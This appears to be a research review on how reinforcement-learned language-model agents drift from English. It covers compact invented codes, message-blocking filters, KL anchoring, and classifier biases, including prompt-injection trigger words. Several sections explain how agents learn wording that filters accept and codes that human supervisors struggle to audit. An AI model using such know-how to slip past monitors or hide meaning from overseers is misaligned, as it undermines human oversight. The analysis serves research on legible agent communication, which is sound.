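People tend to include the word "that" when what follows is hard to predict, so a model that always drops it removes the cue where it is most useful, though a sentence missing one "that" is usually still readable. Clark and colleagues did not test whether people understood the shortened sentences, and their model wrote for an automatic scorer instead of another agent.

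Clark and colleagues suspect that a similar pressure on length explains some of the dense prose of recent commercial models. All nine frontier and near-frontier models they examined used more rare word combinations than human writers did. The cause is uncertain because they could not repeat those models' training with and without that pressure. The trend can also reverse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer difficult features than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons.

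### When one word has to do the work of several

A speaker under a very tight length limit has to pack several meanings into one word, because dropping optional words is not enough. Carmeli and colleagues tested this by limiting how many words GPT-4o could use to describe an image to another copy of itself, which then had to pick that image out of ten. With up to 100 words, the listener chose correctly in 100% of rounds for photographs and 95% for computer-generated scenes of several simple solids. With one word, success fell to 91% for photographs and 50% for the scenes, which rarely have a single distinguishing word. GPT-4o invented 64% of the words it used for the scenes under the one-word limit, but almost none when it could use two. A Qwen model never invented any, so coining words is only one possible response.

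When Carmeli and colleagues asked GPT-4o to design an efficient language, it defined "zorp" as a matte cylinder, "plok" as a small cube, and "snarp" as a zorp close to a plok. The code is compact and partly compositional, but knowing English doesn't help a reader understand it.

For pictures of flags, the designed language was more efficient than English. With messages of about ten characters, GPT-4o's listener succeeded in 89% of rounds, compared with 79% for plain English. To test legibility, Carmeli and colleagues had people and models read GPT-4o's messages about invented flags without its dictionary:

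| Reader | Plain English, up to five words | Designed language, one word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% |
| Average of four models | 80% | 47% |
| People | 85% | 43% |

People still did much better than the 10% expected from guessing, perhaps because many of the invented words combine pieces of English ones. The comparison changes both the length and the language, so it can't show how much of the drop came from each.

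A reader of a compact code also needs to know its rules. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore add the number of bits needed to write down a language's grammar to the number needed to encode its messages under that grammar. A longer grammar can make the messages shorter, which helps agents that already share it, but an outsider has to work out the longer grammar.

### Language models that learn to save tokens

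Language models don't seem to shorten their messages much without pressure to do so. In repeated referential games in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), pairs of people gradually settled on short labels and ended up using about 30% as many content words as at the start, while pairs of models still used about 90%. The models began with detailed descriptions that already worked and kept using them. Carmeli and colleagues cite an experiment in which models did develop efficient conventions over repeated games, provided the objective included both success and message cost.

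Developers now often train models with this kind of objective because tokens cost money. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) describes methods that limit the length of a model's reasoning, and others that penalize an agent for all the tokens it uses over many turns. *LACONIC* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with a token budget kept a model's answers to mathematics problems near the budget and earned at least as much reward as existing methods. For dialogue between agents, *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) credits a training method called OPTIMA with cutting token use by up to 88.5% on mathematics.

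Accuracy and token use don't measure whether people can still read the messages. A large drop in token use might come from removing repetition, which could make a dialogue easier to follow, or from the kind of compression that made Zhu and colleagues' documents hard for students to read.

*When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) describes a way of prompting models to reason together in compact symbols, and warns that people may find such text harder to audit. It proposes that large models use the symbols internally while smaller models write an explanation for people. This would keep most of the savings from the compact symbols, but a supervisor would have to rely on the smaller model to translate them correctly.

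## Does a filter that blocks at random speed up drift?

A filter that blocks whole messages at random should usually slow drift, because every wording is equally likely to be blocked and a more successful code gains less from its success. A filter that blocks single words at random can speed up drift, because a message's chance of getting through depends on its length and how much it repeats. These answers come from original calculations on simplified examples, and no experiment has tested them directly.

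### What experiments exist

No published experiment seems to have taken agents that already write a human language, trained them over a channel that loses messages at random, and compared their wording with that of agents trained over a reliable channel. The pretrained agents in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* drifted over a reliable channel. Vital and colleagues, and Tung and colleagues, trained agents over faulty channels, but those agents did not start with a human language, so they could not drift from one.

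Engineers who build teams of cooperating agents also train them with lost messages. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) lists several such methods. In one, Message-Dropout, Kim and colleagues randomly drop messages from other agents during training so that the team copes better with communication errors later. That work measures how well the team performs, not how its messages change.

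*Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models* (Turkcan, 2026) describes the closest experiment, TalkMesh. Several copies of a small language model each attempt a mathematics problem. The most confident copy writes a hint in ordinary language, and the less confident ones use it to revise their answers. The reward for a hint rises with each wrong answer it corrects and falls with each right answer it spoils, while a KL penalty keeps the writing close to the original model's.

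Turkcan delivered every hint during training and withheld hints only in tests, to measure how much they helped. With 32 copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 59.0% without hints and 72.2% with them. These results show that pretrained agents can learn to send useful messages under an anchor, but not how randomly losing messages would affect their wording.

### When the filter blocks whole messages

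Suppose a filter blocks each message with probability p, whatever its wording, and every blocked round earns the same reward r₀, such as 0. A message that would earn R(m) on a reliable channel then earns an average of

(1 − p)·R(m) + p·r₀.

The second term is the same for every message, so it cancels out of the formula for the anchored solution, which becomes

π(m) ∝ π0(m)·exp((1 − p)·R(m)/β).

Blocking multiplies every difference in reward by 1 − p, which has the same effect on wording as raising the KL weight from β to β/(1 − p).

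Suppose plain wording gets an average reward of 0.8 and a private code gets 1.0. The reference model uses the code in 1% of messages, and β is 0.05. Without blocking, the difference of 0.2 multiplies the code's odds by exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55, and the code ends up in 36% of messages. If the filter blocks 30% of messages, the difference shrinks to 0.14 and multiplies the odds by only about 16.

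| Messages blocked | Share of messages in code after training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 1.5% |

Getting this protection by blocking 30% of messages lowers the average reward from 0.87 to 0.58 if blocked rounds earn 0. Raising β to about 0.071 on a reliable channel instead would produce exactly the same wording with an average reward of 0.83.

Without an anchor, the filter doesn't change the best policy. If every reward is multiplied by 0.7, the code still earns more than plain wording, so an agent that trains for long enough will end up always sending the code, and the filter can only change how long this takes.

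The result also depends on what the agent is anchored to. Vital and colleagues gave their speaker an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varying its symbols. This bonus works like a KL penalty that pulls the speaker toward random strings. When blocking weakens the task reward, the bonus has more influence and the messages become more random. The filter could therefore increase drift in a pretrained speaker that has an entropy bonus and no anchor to English.

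In self-play the listener learns from the same weakened reward. In the earlier game with the words "hat" and "tent", the average reward becomes

(1 − p) × (2s − 1) × (2l − 1),

where s and l are the probabilities that the speaker and listener use the words in their English sense. The filter doesn't change the sign of this product, so the agents still move toward whichever convention is ahead.

All of this assumes one message per round. If the speaker can send the same message twice and the filter blocks or passes each copy independently, the chance that at least one copy arrives rises from 70% to 91%. The agents would then learn to repeat whole messages, though each copy could still be plain English.

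Research on unreliable graders in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards indirectly tests these calculations. A grader that rejects correct answers at random has the same effect on training as a filter that blocks useful messages and counts them as failures. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy when training has a KL penalty or a fixed budget.

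Both findings fit the formula. Random rejections slow the model down without changing where it ends up, unless there is an anchor, in which case they keep the model closer to where it started. This hurts performance in the grading studies, because the reward there pushes the model toward correct answers. In the example with the code, it reduces drift.

### When the filter blocks single words

If the filter blocks each word separately with probability q, wordings no longer have equal chances. Suppose the listener needs every word. A message of n words then succeeds with probability

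(1 − q)ⁿ.

The same formula applies to a filter that checks each word and rejects the whole message if any check misfires. Such a filter blocks long messages more often than short ones, even if it misfires on words at random.

Suppose a 12-word sentence and a 4-word form each earn a reward of 1 if they arrive whole and 0 otherwise. The reference model uses the short form in 1% of messages, and β is again 0.05. On a reliable channel both earn the same reward, so the short form stays at 1%. When q is 5%, the sentence arrives whole 54% of the time and the short form 81%. That difference multiplies the odds of the short form by about 240, which raises its share of messages to 71%.

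| Words blocked | 12-word sentence arrives whole | 4-word form arrives whole | Share of messages in the short form after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| 1% | 89% | 96% | 4% |
| 5% | 54% | 81% | 71% |
| 10% | 28% | 66% | 95% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 6% | 3% |

In this example the filter alone causes the change, since the short form had no advantage without it. The effect fades again at very high blocking rates because hardly any messages succeed, which leaves little difference in reward to learn from. A stronger anchor also limits the change. With q at 5%, doubling β to 0.1 would reduce the share of the short form from 71% to 14%.

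A short message can still be good English, as the four-word sentence "Jenny wears a hat" is. Suppose the reference model sends a plain four-word sentence three times as often as a four-word code. Both gain equally from being short, so the plain sentence stays three times as common. Word blocking is more likely to cause drift when the content doesn't fit into a few words of ordinary English, because then only telegraphic or coded messages are short enough to gain.

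The speaker has a different incentive when the listener can use fragments of a message. If one key word identifies the target, repeating it raises the average reward, as in the earlier game with masked words. With q at 20%, the word gets through 80% of the time if the speaker says it once and 96% if it says it twice, so the average rewards are 0.80 and 0.96. If the reference model repeats the word in 1% of messages and β is 0.05, the trained speaker ends up repeating it in 20%. A third copy raises the chance that the word gets through only to 99.2%.

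The same filter can therefore favour shorter or more repetitive messages, depending on the listener. A listener that has only read complete messages may fail when a word is missing, as the clean pairs did in Vital and colleagues' tests. If that listener isn't trained further, the speaker does better with short messages. A listener that trains on damaged messages can learn to use what remains, so the speaker then benefits from repeating the important words or adding a second clue.

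### Silent blocks and visible blocks

If the training program can detect that a filter blocked a message, it can drop that round from training. Otherwise, the round looks like any other failed round.

Dropping blocked rounds changes the endpoint as well as the speed. In the remaining rounds, every message has the same average reward as on a reliable channel, so the code that earned 1.0 against 0.8 would again end up in 36% of messages, instead of the 14% that silent blocks produced. If the program ignored the rewards from blocked rounds but still applied their KL penalty, the share would stay at 14%.

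Agents learn faster when a slightly better wording is easier to distinguish from a slightly worse one. The number of rounds needed to distinguish them is roughly proportional to the variance of the reward divided by the square of the difference in average reward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a wording that succeeds 90% of the time has a reward variance of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09.

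If a filter silently blocks 30% of messages, the success rate falls to 63% and the variance rises to 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.233. The difference between the two wordings also shrinks to 70% of its former size. The number of rounds needed therefore grows by a factor of

(0.233/0.09)/0.7² ≈ 5.3.

If the program drops the blocked rounds, it only has to replace the missing 30%, which takes 1/0.7, or about 1.4 times as many rounds. For agents with success rate s on a reliable channel, the factor for silent blocks is

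(1 − (1 − p)·s) / ((1 − p)·(1 − s)).

| Success rate without blocking | Silent blocks, scored as failures | Visible blocks, dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 times as many rounds | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 44 | 1.4 |

Silent blocks harm learning most when the agents are already good at the task. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time rarely fails because of its wording, so each such failure is informative. A silent filter adds many more failures that have nothing to do with wording, and the agent can't tell the two kinds apart.

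The delay slows the move away from English, because a private code's small advantage takes longer to show up. But where English works better than a garbled alternative, that advantage also takes longer to show up, so the reward does less to correct mistakes.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a similar slowdown for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has a model write several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They describe a grader by a single number, J, which is 1 minus the rate at which the grader accepts wrong answers, minus the rate at which it rejects correct ones. Silent blocking at 30% corresponds to a J of 0.7.

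In their model, learning moves in the right direction whenever J is above 0, and random errors affect only its speed. The slowdown gets worse near the end of training. With a perfect grader, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, so doubling the time cuts it to a quarter. If the grader sometimes rejects correct answers, the share falls in proportion to 1/t, so doubling the time only halves it. This agrees with the table, where silent blocks do the most damage at high success rates.

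Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs, with artificial errors added to the grading. The predicted reversal at J = 0 appeared, but because real training has a limited budget, slower learning can also lead to a worse result. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, runs in which most of the grading errors were wrong rejections scored 16.0, compared with 20.8 for runs without errors.

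Standard GRPO also divides each reward difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Silent blocks raise that standard deviation if the agents usually succeed. With 90% success and 30% blocking, it rises from 0.30 to 0.48, so a difference between two wordings shrinks to about 43% of its original size instead of 70%. A separate KL penalty would then hold the messages even closer to the reference model.

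The effect of random blocking also depends on whether messages are blocked singly or together. If an outage blocks every message in a GRPO group, all of them earn the same reward and the update is zero. If a filter blocks only some of the group, the update favors the messages that happened to get through. Experiments with randomly reversed grades show a similar contrast. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which reversing the grades of whole groups up to 15% of the time kept the best score within 2 points of normal, while reversing 10% of individual grades lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Reversed grades also reward wrong answers, so these figures don't transfer directly to blocking.

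### Could noisy updates let wording wander?

The calculations so far concern average rewards, but each training update uses a limited sample of messages. Silent blocking makes that sample more random, which might speed up one kind of drift even while the average effect slows it. No experiment has tested this hypothesis with a filter.

Suppose "jenny has a hat" and "jenny has a hat on" work equally well. In one batch, the filter by chance blocks more messages without "on" than with it. The update then makes "on" slightly more likely, although the word didn't help the listener. The next batch may make it less likely. Over many updates, these random changes can add up to a random walk, in which the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of updates.

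In the earlier example, with 90% success and 30% silent blocking, the variance of the reward is roughly 2.6 times as high as on a reliable channel, and so is the variance of each accidental push. Training also needs about 1.4 times as many rounds for the reward to have the same average effect. Together these multiply the variance of the walk by about 3.7, so an unrewarded feature wanders about 1.9 times as far. Dropping the blocked rounds would remove this extra wandering, because the remaining rounds are no noisier than those on a reliable channel.

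Some wandering is harmless, such as between "has a hat" and "has a hat on", which are both English. It becomes drift if the agents reach ungrammatical wordings that work equally well, or if the meanings of their words change. Two agents with a weak grasp of English might also wander so far that swapping the meanings of "hat" and "tent" earns more reward than keeping them, and training would then push them further from English. Once a wording's probability falls to almost zero, the speaker stops sampling it, so training can't easily bring it back.

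Larger batches would limit the random walk by averaging out sampling luck, and smaller updates would limit it by shortening each step. A KL penalty would also pull unrewarded features back toward the reference model. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that even without this penalty, whichever of several equally successful answers is most common at the start will come to dominate, because the model samples it more often and so reinforces it more. This would favour ordinary English if the reference model gives it much higher probability than the alternatives. But the theory describes average updates and leaves out the sampling luck that could cause the walk.

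Experiments with random rewards show that luck alone can change a pretrained model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with rewards decided by the equivalent of a coin toss. In one set of 16 runs, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model started at 13.5% accuracy. It gained an average of only 4.5 percentage points, but the best run reached 80%. A filter leaves more useful signal in the reward than a coin toss does, and the study measured accuracy instead of wording. The result therefore shows only that the noise does not always average out over a training run.

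Mao and colleagues' results also suggest that a random reward does not push a model in every direction equally. When they replaced the arithmetic questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, a later version of the model rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The prompt brought out certain habits, which the random reward could then reinforce. In a referential game, a prompt that asks for an English description might similarly keep accidental changes within English.

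Researchers disagree about why random rewards have this effect. One explanation is clipping, which limits how much one update can change an output's probability and may favour outputs that are already likely. If so, noise would strengthen a speaker's most common phrases instead of letting them change at random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting evidence, including experiments in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes made reasoning worse.

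Clark and colleagues and Sullivan and Koller both found that wording differed between random seeds, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But runs can also diverge because each settles on a different wording that earns slightly more reward. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the noise while keeping the average reward the same.

A filter that blocks nearly every message may also leave the model with too little reward for its weights to change at all. Sullivan and Koller suggest that their Gemma model drifted less than their Llama model for a similar reason. Gemma solved fewer problems, so it received fewer useful updates and its weights stayed closer to where they started.

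### When the agents' interests conflict

Game theorists have studied cheap talk between parties who want different outcomes. They found that random message loss can make honest communication possible.

The best-known example comes from Myerson's *Communication, correlated equilibria and incentive compatibility* (1994). *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) sets out the payoffs. The speaker knows whether the world is in state A or state B, which are equally likely, and the listener chooses X, Y or Z. Each cell gives the speaker's payoff first and the listener's second.

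| Listener's choice | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Y | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Z | −1, 0 | 0, 3 |

If messages always arrive, honest communication fails. If the listener believed the messages, it would choose X when told A and Z when told B. In state B, the speaker would then get 0 for telling the truth and 1 for claiming A, so it would lie. The listener therefore ignores the message and chooses Y, which gives it 2 on average, compared with 1.5 for X or Z. The speaker gets 1 on average.

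Now suppose the speaker can communicate only by carrier pigeon, and half the pigeons get shot down on the way. The speaker sends a pigeon in state A and stays silent in state B:

- **If a pigeon arrives**, the listener knows the state is A and chooses X.
- **If no pigeon arrives**, the state may be B, or the pigeon may have died. The probability of A is now one third. Y and Z each earn the listener 2 on average, and X earns 1, so the listener can do no better than Y.

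The speaker has no reason to cheat. In state B, it earns 2 by staying silent, which leads to Y, but would earn only 1.5 on average by sending a pigeon, which would lead to X half the time. In state A, it earns 1 on average by sending the pigeon and 0 by staying silent. Compared with the reliable channel, the speaker's average payoff rises from 1 to 1.5 and the listener's from 2 to 2.25.

Whether this arrangement lasts depends on how many pigeons die. If only 30% died, the probability of state A after silence would be 23%, and the listener would prefer Z. The speaker would then do better by sending pigeons in state B too, and the arrangement would collapse. If more than half died, the arrangement would last, but both parties would gain less because fewer useful messages would arrive.

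The listener also must not be told when a pigeon is lost. A notice that a pigeon had died would reveal state A just as its arrival would, and the absence of both would reveal state B, so the sender would again be tempted to lie. Visible blocks help cooperative agents learn faster, but they can remove the uncertainty that makes honesty worthwhile for agents with conflicting interests.

In *Noisy talk* (2007), Blume, Board and Kawamura proved a more general result for a channel that replaces messages instead of losing them. The state is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The listener wants to choose an action equal to that number, while the speaker wants a slightly higher one. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen action and their ideal. With a small probability, the listener receives a random message instead of the real one and can't tell the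 difference. For almost every size of disagreement, a small enough amount of this noise can make both better off. At a suitable noise level, they can do as well as with any other communication device, including an impartial mediator.

Suppose the speaker wants an action 0.2 higher than the listener does. On a reliable channel, the speaker can credibly report only whether the number is below 0.1. The listener's average squared error is then 0.061, compared with 0.083 without any communication. If the channel replaces 10% of messages, the dividing point can move to about 0.23, which makes the report more informative. The listener's error falls to 0.054 despite the replaced messages, and the speaker gains by the same amount.

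The speaker reserves one exact message for high numbers and picks at random from all the others when the number is low. Almost every garbled message then looks like a low report. The listener therefore chooses a higher action after low reports than it would if no messages were garbled, which reduces the speaker's incentive to exaggerate.

These results depend on the parties sharing some interests. In the earlier game where each agent wanted the hat for itself, the listener did best to keep the hat whatever the speaker's values were, so losing messages would change nothing. The results also show only that such arrangements are stable once both sides follow them. It is not known whether agents like the self-interested negotiators that Cao and colleagues trained would discover them through reinforcement learning.

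If English-speaking agents did discover them, the messages could become harder to interpret even though every sentence stayed fluent. In the pigeon example, silence carries information, but a log of delivered messages would not record it. In Blume and colleagues' arrangement, the speaker uses almost the whole range of messages to report a low number, so a reader would see many different messages with the same meaning.

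## What changes when the filter reacts to wording?

A filter that reacts to wording can speed up drift even if its mistakes look random, because training favours whichever harmless phrasing the filter blocks less often. This effect comes from the difference in blocking rates between phrasings, so a filter that makes few mistakes can cause more drift than one that makes many but spreads them evenly across phrasings.

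### Why a classifier's mistakes look random

Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 5% of harmless messages. The blocked messages in the operator's log are about hats, tents and trees, and have nothing obvious in common. The log could come from a filter that blocks each harmless message with a probability of 5%, or from one that always blocks one in 20 harmless phrasings and lets the rest through.

Most classifiers give the text a score and block the message if the score crosses a threshold, so the same message in the same context normally gets the same result each time. For one exact message, f(m) is then close to 0 or 1. A rate such as 20% for a phrase is an average over the many messages and contexts in which it appears. The operator could tell a classifier from a blind filter by resending the blocked messages. A blind filter would let about 95% of them through, while a classifier would block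 nearly all of them again.

Developers test for such patterns using harmless prompts that contain alarming words. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?" from the XSTest collection. The classifier it describes wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts. Several versions of the classifier in *PGuard* (2026) wrongly flagged 6% to 15% of queries in XSTest and a similar collection, but only about 4% to 5% of ordinary harmless queries.

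A filter can also be more likely to flag a text that contains several suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports tests on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a text. IBM's Granite classifier wrongly flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. The paper's own classifier flagged none of them, so a classifier doesn't have to react to these words.

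A filter's reaction to a word can also depend on the subject of the text. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examines language-model agents trained to resist prompt injection, using 61 harmless samples. Agents trained with the StruQ method refused about 70% of samples containing words such as "ignore" or "override", whatever the subject. Agents trained with the SecAlign method refused 3% to 7% of such samples when the text was general, but 45% to 65% when it was about security.

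Dialect is the best-known case. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English, according to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Part of the problem lay in the training labels. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect.

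Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, found similar gaps in filters for image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,400 harmless image descriptions in five English dialects. The open-source filter NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of the descriptions in Standard American English, 32.4% in African American Vernacular English and 43.8% in Chicano English. For example, it gave a description of an unmade bed with a laptop a toxicity score of 0.07 in the standard version and 0.69 in the African American Vernacular version, above the flagging threshold of 0.5.

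Kim and colleagues tested whether the filters were just reacting to unfamiliar text. They added random typos to the standard descriptions until these had changed as much as the dialect versions, as measured by a separate language model. The typos did not reproduce the effect. The effect also differed between dialects. NSFW-T flagged Indian English about as often as Standard American English, but it flagged Jamaican English only about half as often. OpenAI's moderation tool wrongly flagged 0.2% of the standard descriptions.

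### How much pressure a difference creates

No experiment seems to have trained English-speaking agents through such a filter and measured their drift, so the following numbers are original calculations. If blocked rounds earn 0, message m earns an average of (1 − f(m))·R(m). For two wordings a and b that earn the same reward R when they arrive, the formula for the anchored solution gives

π(b)/π(a) = [π0(b)/π0(a)] · exp((f(a) − f(b))·R/β).

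Suppose *a* is ordinary English and *b* is an odd wording that the reference model uses in 1% of messages. Each earns a reward of 1 when it arrives. The filter blocks *a* 20% of the time and never blocks *b*.

| KL weight β | Share of odd wording after training | Share of all messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 19% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 13% |
| 0.02 | over 99% | 0.1% |

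If the filter blocked both wordings 20% of the time, b would stay at 1%. The last column shows that the filter makes fewer mistakes as the agents move to wording it accepts. An operator might miss the problem because this looks like an improvement.

The odd wording can spread even if it works less well than English. Since a now earns only 0.8 on average, b spreads if it earns more than 0.8 when it arrives. In self-play, the listener then sees b more often and may learn to understand it better, which would raise its reward further.

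The next table applies the formula to measured differences, with β at 0.05 and a reward of 1. It shows how far the less-blocked wording would rise from 1%. None of these filters was used to train agents, so the last column only indicates how strong the pressure would be.

| Filter | Harmless texts compared | False positives | Final share of less-blocked wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | Chicano and Standard American English | 43.8% and 15.6% | 74% |
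| NSFW-T | African American and Standard American English | 32.4% and 15.6% | 22% |
| Granite | Three suspicious words and one | 10.6% and 1.8% | 6% |
| Qwen3Guard | Three suspicious words and one | 3.5% and 0% | 2% |
| NSFW-T | Indian and Standard American English | 15.7% and 15.6% | 1% |

With a moderate anchor, a difference of a few percentage points in how often the filter blocks two wordings has little effect, while a difference of nearly 30 points can replace most of what the agent says. The agent shifts toward the wording that the filter blocks less often. NSFW-T would push speakers of Chicano English toward Standard American English, and a filter that blocked garbled text more often than plain English would work against drift.

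Drift also depends on whether the agent can avoid the blocked phrase in ordinary English. Suppose the reference model uses "wearing" in 60% of messages, other plain phrasings such as "has a hat on" in 39%, and an odd wording in 1%. If the filter blocks only messages with "wearing", 20% of the time, then with β at 0.05 the other plain phrasings rise to 95% and the odd wording to only 2.4%, so the agents mostly stop using "wearing" but still write ordinary English. If the filter instead blocks all the plain phrasings 20% of the time, the odd wording rises to 36%.

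### No intention is needed

Agents can learn to avoid blocked wording without any information that a filter exists, because policy-gradient training treats a silently blocked message like any other failure. Training can also discourage similar phrasings that the speaker has never tried, since the speaker's weights affect many messages at once.

Other learning methods may not respond this way. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied what agents learn when something changes their actions before they take effect. In one test, an agent crossing a grid could pick up whisky for a small reward, but this made its later moves partly random and the goal harder to reach. Evolution strategies, which favour whatever behaviour earns the most total reward, learned to avoid the whisky. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action as if the agent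 could freely choose its later ones, did not.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning ignores such changes under certain conditions. They did not test REINFORCE or GRPO. Both methods credit a message with the reward that followed, whether or not the message arrived, so they should respond to a filter as evolution strategies would. However, an agent that ignores such changes also won't learn to avoid real damage to itself.

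### Games with forbidden words

The party game Taboo works much like a filter with a known word list. One player describes a target word without using it or several related words, and another guesses it. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested two language models on 194 Italian cards in *Don't Say It!*. When the prompt did not list the forbidden words, only 34% of descriptions by Google's Gemma and 25% by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (without step-by-step reasoning) happened to follow the rules. When the prompt listed them, the figures rose to 91% and 72%.

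In another condition, software prevented the models from writing the forbidden words. People guessed the target from 38% of these descriptions, compared with 23% when the models had only been told to avoid the words. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the software led the models to write more precise paraphrases, while the instruction made them overly cautious. People guessed the target from 85% of the descriptions that other people had written carefully. The human test did not include model descriptions written without a ban, so it didn't measure how much the ban itself reduced understanding.

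One version of the software also blocked much more than intended. It excluded any vocabulary entry that began with a forbidden word, or that a forbidden word began with, an average of 469 entries per card. On one card, a forbidden phrase contained the Italian words for "for" and "the", and the software excluded 2,171 entries, including common prepositions.

Candussio and colleagues did not train their models, but *Playpen* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on seven dialogue games, including Taboo. A program enforced the rules. The score for Taboo rewarded quick success, following *Clembench* (2023), which awards 100 points divided by the number of attempts, or none after three failures.

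| Training | Score on the training games | Score on following general instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 77 |
| Imitating successful games | 40 | 67 |
| GRPO in self-play | 25 | 77 |

GRPO brought a smaller gain than imitation but did not harm the model's ability to follow instructions. It also improved play on games outside the training set. Horst and colleagues argue that the games encourage normal language because players have to understand each other to succeed. But both players in the GRPO training were the same model, and the study did not test whether people could understand its clues, so the players could have developed a private code.

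Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, used a competitive word game. An attacker knows the target word and tries to make the defender say it, without saying it first. The defender tries to work out the word, and loses by saying it unknowingly. Cheng and colleagues trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters through three rounds of self-play, with a KL penalty and extra supervised data to preserve their general language skills.

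When Cheng and colleagues also trained the models to be less likely to repeat choices from episodes with below-average outcomes, training became unstable and damaged the models' general language. They therefore trained each player only on episodes it won. The models improved on most reasoning tests, and both players began to say less during the game. They may have learned to win faster, but saying less is also safer when any word could lose the game. A filter might likewise push agents toward short or vague messages instead of a code.

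### How people respond to moderation

People also change their wording to avoid automated moderation. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) describes this on TikTok, citing 2023 work by Steen and colleagues. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) includes survey questions about several kinds of substitution. Unlike agents in training, these users usually know a filter exists and choose their substitutes deliberately. They also have to be understood by a wide audience, which limits how far their wording can change.

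*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) measured this trade-off with 700 examples and seven language models. As the wording moved further from the original, the models detected it less often but also understood it less well. The study used no human readers. Agents that train together face a weaker trade-off, because their listener can learn the new wording while outsiders can't.

### Reducing the pressure

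A stronger KL penalty helps in proportion to how uneven the filter is. To keep the odds of the less-blocked wording from more than doubling, β must be at least

(f(a) − f(b))·R/0.69.

With a reward of 1, the penalty is about 0.29 for a difference of 20 percentage points and 0.06 for a difference of 4. A penalty strong enough for a very uneven filter would also prevent many useful changes in what the agents say.

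Developers can instead make the filter treat paraphrases alike. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model paraphrase responses and trained safety classifiers to give all versions of a response similar scores. They measured how often at least one paraphrase changed the classifier's verdict, averaging over responses it had first rated safe, unsafe or uncertain. Training reduced this rate by 45% to 81%, depending on the classifier, and usually improved accuracy slightly. However, using the simple average score as the training target biased the classifiers toward rating responses safe.

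Most of these changes affected borderline or apparently unsafe responses. Even before training, fewer than 1% of the responses that a classifier confidently rated safe had a paraphrase that changed the verdict. The pressure on clearly harmless messages may therefore be small as long as agents use ordinary English.

The training worked less well for unusual styles such as pirate talk and legal language. Pinneri and Louizos report that the gains carried over, but among responses first rated confidently safe, the share with a changed verdict rose from 6% to 10% for Llama Guard and from 19% to 27% for Granite Guardian. More false alarms would be a nuisance for people who write in unusual styles, but might also discourage agents from drifting into those styles.

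Kim and colleagues removed the gap between dialects by retraining the NSFW-T filter on equal numbers of examples from each. This fix requires developers to know the relevant groups in advance, which is harder when agents invent new wording during training.

Another option is to leave blocked episodes out of training. With blind blocking, this restores the rewards of a reliable channel. With a filter that reacts to wording, the result depends on the training method:

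- **REINFORCE without a baseline:** A blocked round with a reward of 0 already contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, so leaving it out does not remove the pressure.
- **REINFORCE with a baseline from delivered rounds:** Equally useful wordings have the same average advantage, so in a simple model with a KL penalty the filter no longer affects the endpoint. But while both wordings score above the baseline, the one that arrives more often gets more upward updates. Its lead can persist if training stops early or has no anchor.
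- **Repeated imitation of successful episodes:** The pressure remains, because the delivered examples contain too few of the blocked wording. If the filter blocks a 20% of the time and never blocks b, each round multiplies the odds of b by 1/0.8, or 1.25. From 1%, b would reach 9% after ten rounds and 47% after 20, if the model copied the examples exactly and had no anchor.

A cleaner solution would be to deliver blocked messages to the listener in simulated training and score them normally, while keeping the filter for real use. The speaker would then have no reason to prefer wording that the filter accepts. But this, like leaving out blocked rounds, would also remove the penalty for messages that the filter was right to block. Developers would need another way to discourage harmful messages, such as a separate content check that doesn't depend on phrasing.

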